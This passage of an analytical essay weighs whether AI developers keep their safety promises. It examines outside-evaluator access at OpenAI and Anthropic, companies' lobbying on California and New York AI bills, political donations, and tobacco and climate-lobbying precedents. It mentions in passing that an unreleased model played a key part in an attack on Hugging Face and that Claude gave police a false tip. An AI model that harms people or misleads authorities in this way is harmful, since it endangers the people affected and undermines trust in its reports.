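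The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters more. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff will study at least one such model but may publish only what they learn about released ones. An unreleased model played a key part in the attack on Hugging Face, so a finding about a similar model might never reach the public. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the ban is less serious if the committee is willing to act on them.

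OpenAI also controls much of what its assessors can learn from its staff. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors also can't read the company's internal messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

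Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, so the pilot doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. These are fair points about a first attempt, and OpenAI may still keep the promise if it widens the access later. Mowshowitz notes that the company presented the programme as meeting its commitments under a White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge, which would be a convenient way to let the pledge lapse.

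Letting in outsiders is more informative than publishing a safety framework because a developer with something to hide has more to lose from it. How informative it is depends on the terms of access. An unreliable developer could comfortably accept an evaluator who sees only selected tests and can't publish the worst results, but it would hesitate to admit six people whose reports it couldn't block. Anthropic's terms are therefore the stronger signal. In November, METR used its independence there to publish its view that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed a threshold that the company said they had not.

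Even so, no arrangement of this kind has yet been tested by a finding that would stop a major release. A company can also let an agreement expire. Doing so after an unfavourable report would be stronger evidence against the company than never having invited outsiders.

OpenAI's pilot lets outside organizations report what OpenAI refuses them, a practice other developers could copy. Transluce may ask for more access as it goes along, and it will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm an employee's statement. Outsiders will then be able to count refusals as well as incidents, and a developer can't lower the number of refusals by searching less for incidents.

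## Lobbying and public advocacy for rules

A developer that invites outside evaluators in can later let the agreement lapse, but if it helps pass a law that requires audits, it can no longer end them on its own. A company that expects to break its safety promises therefore has reason to prefer that they stay voluntary.

Calling for regulation in general doesn't commit a developer to anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reliable developer has a 0.9 probability of making such a call and an unreliable one has a 0.8 probability. The call would raise an outsider's confidence that the developer is reliable from 50 percent to 53 percent. If a reliable developer had a 0.5 probability of endorsing a specific bill with penalties and an unreliable one had a 0.2 probability, an endorsement would raise that confidence from 50 percent to 71 percent. Declining to endorse the bill would lower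 it only to 38 percent, because a reliable developer may think the bill is badly written.

Advocacy also helps test the excuse developers usually give for loosening a commitment, which is that rivals would not match it. A company that would gladly slow down if its rivals did has a strong reason to want a law that makes them slow down. If it opposes every such law, outsiders have reason to doubt the excuse.

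But a company may support a rule because it hurts competitors. *CSR Needs CPR* (Lyon, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) quotes the economist George Stigler's view that industries generally acquire regulation and benefit most from it. In 2009, for example, Philip Morris supported a law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco. Smaller rivals called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because its limits on advertising would make it harder for them to catch up with the market leader. In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a similar strategy of "regulatory capture".

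This explanation fits California's SB 53 poorly, because the law's main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold and 0.01 percent for one with $50 billion. This favours the largest developers over mid-sized ones, but a start-up would pay nothing. A company that backs a rule for selfish reasons will probably still comply with it, since it chose a rule it could easily afford. But its support is weak evidence of whether it would keep a promise it can't easily afford.

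### Companies that lobby against their own pledges

Lyon and colleagues argue that a company's lobbying can affect the environment more than anything it does in its own operations, yet most ratings of corporate responsibility ignore it. None of the 37 issues they list from the ratings firm MSCI explicitly covers political activity. They cite Dow Chemical and Corning, whose chief executives signed an open letter urging the United States to stay in the Paris climate agreement while both companies were supporting a lobbying group that wanted it to leave.

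Lyon and colleagues don't expect companies to support policies that would badly damage them. In their example, it would be unreasonable to ask an oil company to back limits on fracking, but reasonable to ask it to back limits on greenhouse gas leaks from fracking, which would add little to its costs. The same standard seems fair for AI developers. Opposing a ban on its main product reveals very little about a developer, but opposing a legal duty to do what it has already promised reveals more.

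Companies' lobbying often seems to conflict with their pledges. InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks corporate lobbying on climate, judged 58 percent of the large companies it studied to be at risk of "net zero greenwashing" because of such conflicts. This doesn't show that those companies went on to miss their targets. According to HKU Business School's *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, many companies that publicly support climate action lobby against it, sometimes through trade associations. The underlying study, *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (2026), counts lobbying and lawsuits among the main causes of the failure of the Clean Power Plan, an American rule meant to cut emissions from power stations.

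The best numbers on whether lobbying predicts conduct come from Kwon, Lowry and Verardo (2022), *Environmental lobbying, innovation, and the green transition*. American companies must disclose how much they spend on lobbying and on which issues, but not which side they take, so Kwon and colleagues inferred the side from the lobbyists' political donations. They classed environmental lobbying as "brown", or against environmental rules, if more than three quarters of the lobbyist's donations went to Republicans, and as "green" if the lobbyist gave mainly to Democrats. Using about 2,000 annual records from 2012 to 2020, they compared each company's lobbying with the toxic emissions it reported to the government over the next three years.

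Companies that spent a larger share of their lobbying budget on brown lobbying had higher emissions in later years. An increase of one standard deviation, or about 17 percentage points of the budget, was associated with emissions 23 percent higher after one year, 21 percent after two and 18 percent after three. Neither green lobbying nor green technology patents predicted emissions, though the estimate for green lobbying is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. Yet MSCI's environmental ratings rose with green patents and did not vary with brown lobbying.

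As a check, Kwon and colleagues repeated the analysis with lobbying on other subjects. Hiring Republican lobbyists for those subjects did not predict emissions, so the result doesn't merely reflect a company's politics.

The result is still fragile. The standard errors imply a 95 percent range for the first-year figure of roughly 1 to 50 percent, and the later figures are not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Kwon and colleagues compared companies within the same industry but did not follow changes within a company or adjust for how much it already polluted. Heavy polluters have the most to lose from environmental rules, so they may lobby against them and keep polluting. In that case, someone who already knew a company's emissions would learn little from its lobbying. Lobbying could still be a useful clue about AI developers, because their safety practices are much harder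 to observe than emissions.

### The Frank Statement

On January 4, 1954, American cigarette companies published the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. Experiments on mice had recently linked smoking to cancer. The companies said they believed their products were not harmful, and called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration" in their business. They promised to pay for research into smoking and health and to cooperate closely with the people responsible for protecting public health.

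For more than forty years afterwards, the companies publicly treated the danger of smoking as an open question, though many of their own scientists privately disagreed. In 1953 a chemist at R.J. Reynolds had reviewed the published research and concluded that it tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Some executives may have honestly expected further research to show that cigarettes were safe, but this became harder to believe as the companies' own evidence of harm grew and their public position stayed the same.

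Outsiders could prove the contradiction only after lawsuits in the 1990s forced the tobacco companies to hand over internal documents. The federal government sued in 1999. The trial lasted nine months, with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits, according to the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009). The government showed that the heads of five companies had met in 1953 to plan a response to public concern and had jointly hired a public relations firm. The companies argued that their pledges were not false when made and that they had kept them. In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*.

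Kessler also had to predict future conduct from past conduct, because she could restrain a company only if it was reasonably likely to break the law again. She considered whether the violations formed a pattern, whether they were deliberate, and whether the business would offer more opportunities to break the law. She found that most of the companies were reasonably likely to do so. They were still making misleading statements during the trial, and veteran employees still ran them.

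Liggett, a smaller manufacturer, passed Kessler's test because it had admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, restricted its own advertising, and helped the authorities with their cases against the other companies. The D.C. Circuit records that Kessler also gave weight to the fact that Liggett had little opportunity to offend, because it sold discount cigarettes with little advertising. Liggett's break with the industry was much better evidence than the Frank Statement, because it gave the other companies' opponents something they could use in court.

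Unlike the tobacco companies, many AI developers publicly emphasise the dangers of their product, so the contradiction to look for is between asking for rules in public and resisting them in private. Time magazine found a small example in 2023, when it obtained a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials the year before. In it, OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems like GPT-3 should not count as inherently high-risk under the AI Act. When Time published the paper, Altman had recently been touring the world calling for regulation.

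### What developers said and what they asked for

| Company | General statement | Position on specific rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman asks the Senate for a licensing agency (May 2023) | Opposes SB 1047 (August 2024); seeks relief from state laws (March 2025) |
| Anthropic | Amodei tells the Senate that models should have to pass safety tests before release (July 2023) | Asks for weaker enforcement in SB 1047 (July 2024); endorses SB 53 (September 2025) |
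| Google | Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, calls AI "too important not to regulate" (May 2023) | Objects to SB 1047 (summer 2024); seeks federal pre-emption (March 2025) |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, tells senators that Congress should support innovation and safeguards (September 2023) | Objects to SB 1047 (summer 2024); funds candidates friendly to the industry (from August 2025) |

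The first serious test was SB 1047, a California bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a safety plan, and allowed the state to sue those that didn't. A State Assembly committee called the bill a "strong framework for effective oversight" and noted that it would also require outside audits from 2028.

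On August 21, 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose California's AI safety bill. The company supported the aim of safe development but argued that the federal government should handle national security risks, such as biological weapons, and that a patchwork of state laws would drive talent out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is slightly unfair, because OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing rules on such weapons. But it didn't say which of the bill's requirements it would object to if Congress imposed them.

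A company can reasonably prefer federal rules, and outsiders can judge whether that preference is sincere by looking at which federal rules it supports. OpenAI named three bills in Congress, which would have backed a government institute for AI safety, given researchers access to computing resources, and paid for AI education. None would have required OpenAI to do anything before releasing a model. OpenAI also cited President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. That March, OpenAI proposed that companies working voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state laws. In May, two years after he asked senators for a licensing agency, Altman told them that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind because Chinese competition had grown in the meantime. Either way, his 2023 testimony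 was a poor guide to what OpenAI would ask for once a specific rule was proposed.

Anthropic took a middle position on SB 1047. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if the legislature replaced "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence, meaning that the state would mostly punish companies whose carelessness had led to a catastrophe and would not police their safety plans beforehand. This differed greatly from the compulsory pre-release tests that Amodei had recommended a year earlier. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, and that it had found many ambiguities when it first applied its own policy. Its later trouble with that policy's thresholds gives the argument some support. Samin counts this lobbying among his reasons for distrusting the company.

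The legislature made many of the changes. It dropped a planned new agency and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. It still objected to the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, to short deadlines for reporting incidents, and to whistleblower protections that it thought were too broad. Anthropic never formally endorsed the bill. Google and Meta had both sent written objections that summer. Meta mainly worried that it might become liable for what other people did with its openly released models. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

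Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was much lighter. It left out the audits and let developers choose their own thresholds. On August 12, 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had joined the EU's Code of Practice or had a safety agreement with the federal government. TechNet and other trade associations with Google and Meta as members opposed the bill. On September 8, Anthropic endorsed the bill and asked that regulators be able to update the rules as the technology changed.

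Anthropic was the first leading developer to endorse SB 53, three weeks before Newsom signed it, when its support could still matter. But it also said that the bill would formalise what it and other developers already did. By the test that Downs and colleagues applied to treaties, this was a shallow commitment. Anthropic gave up the freedom to stop publishing a framework later, which is worth something, but it could still rewrite the framework.

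The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher than the final law. It would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that month that multimillion-dollar fines for minor violations could threaten smaller companies. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state assembly, called this misleading because the bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power to train their models, and his argument was the stronger one. The AI Alliance, a group that Meta and IBM founded, called the bill unworkable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI then praised it. Praise for a law that has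 already passed is almost no evidence that a company will keep its safety promises, because the company gives up nothing by offering it.

Pre-emption, in which Congress overrides state laws, divided the companies more clearly. In March 2025 Google asked the Trump administration to support pre-empting state laws on the most advanced models. In June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were pressing the Senate for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. That month Amodei publicly opposed the ban as too blunt and proposed a national standard requiring developers to disclose their safety practices. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

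A ban on state laws without a federal replacement would have freed every developer, including Anthropic, from rules such as SB 53. Anthropic's opposition to the ban is therefore better evidence than its endorsement of SB 53, which required little of the company. Still, Amodei's proposed national standard would only have required disclosure. None of the four companies in the table campaigned in these debates for a law that would make all of them pause, although Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had by then made safeguards depend partly on what rivals did.

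### Money in elections

Leading the Future, a group of political committees that wants one light national framework instead of state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its largest backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who together with his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025. Its first target was Bores, who was running for Congress.

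The Brockmans' donation was personal. OpenAI told its staff in February 2026 that the company would not fund such groups and that employees were free to support their own causes. The donation shouldn't count as OpenAI's position, but it is evidence about one of the people who would help decide whether OpenAI keeps an expensive promise.

Meta set up a political committee for California elections in August 2025 and a national one for state races the next month. The New York Times reported that by February 2026 Meta had put about $65 million of company money into such efforts to help candidates friendly to the AI industry.

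Anthropic also spent company money on the other side. On February 12, 2026, it gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and opposes pre-emption without a strong federal standard. A committee linked to the group spent about $450,000 supporting Bores. Donors to such "social welfare" groups can legally stay anonymous, as Lyon and colleagues explain, so Anthropic chose to disclose its gift.

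| Donor | Whose money | Amount | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Personal | $25 million in 2025 | A national framework in place of state laws |
| Meta | Company | About $65 million by February 2026 | State candidates friendly to the industry |
| Anthropic | Company | $20 million in February 2026 | Candidates who favour AI safeguards |

These sums are small for the companies. Anthropic's gift was about 0.14 percent of its annualised revenue that month, so the size of the gift is weak evidence of how much the company would sacrifice for safety. The choice of recipients is better evidence, since Anthropic was paying to elect people who might regulate it. A sceptic could answer that Anthropic expected to shape those rules, or that the gift pleased its employees.

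Twelve days later, Anthropic removed its pause commitment. The two decisions are consistent with its stated view that one company achieves little by pausing alone and that rules should bind everyone, although critics may see hypocrisy in them. They are also consistent with a company that favors rules more when they are not close to passing. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need to see whether Anthropic supports a demanding rule that is about to pass and would prevent one of its releases.

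### Whether supporters complied better

If advocacy predicts compliance, developers that backed a rule should comply with it better than those that didn't. SB 53 offers little evidence on this so far, because it has been in force for less than a year and only one leading developer clearly endorsed it before it passed.

Zhu's counts allow one comparison, across the five explained revisions that developers made after the law took effect. Anthropic, which made one of them, failed to make 67 percent of its material changes clear. The other four companies, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Naver, together failed to make 102 of 153 clear, also 67 percent. Anthropic did slightly better on changes left out of the explanation altogether, at 31 percent against 37 percent for the others.

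So Anthropic, the law's most prominent supporter, was about as open as companies that had not endorsed it. This is weak evidence, because the law requires a company to justify material changes but not to list each one, and Anthropic explained its reasons at great length. The best-known accusations of breaking SB 53 are against OpenAI, which had wanted compliance with other rules to count instead. That points the other way, but the accusations are unproven and OpenAI attracts more scrutiny than most companies.

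The example of SB 1047 also suggests that public support for rules does not reliably predict a developer's later conduct. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said in August 2024 that California should probably pass the bill, which would have made developers publish their safety plans. Less than a year later, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, and it has never explained a revision of its framework.

A company's objections to proposed rules may be more useful than its endorsements, because they may show which particular duties it will find hard to meet. In 2024 Anthropic complained about short deadlines for reporting incidents, which SB 1047 set at 72 hours. In 2026 it took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police about Claude's false tip. One case doesn't prove a pattern, and the tip probably fell outside any such law.

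Testing whether a developer's support for a legal duty predicts its compliance would require a record, made before the vote, of each developer's position on each duty, and a measure of compliance that doesn't depend on what the developer publishes. It would also require information on how each developer behaved before the law passed, since a company may support a duty because it already meets it. California has some of this information but keeps the incident reports confidential.

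Even with full access, there may be too few developers to tell whether those that support a rule are more likely to follow it. Suppose that, of the twelve developers with safety frameworks, six had supported a duty and six had opposed it, and that five of the supporters and three of the opponents then met it. If support made no difference, a gap at least that large in the supporters' favour would still arise by chance about 27 percent of the time. Older industries could provide a larger sample. Researchers could match companies' lobbying on a particular pollution or workplace rule with inspectors' records from after it took effect, and see whether the companies that had asked for the rule broke it less often.
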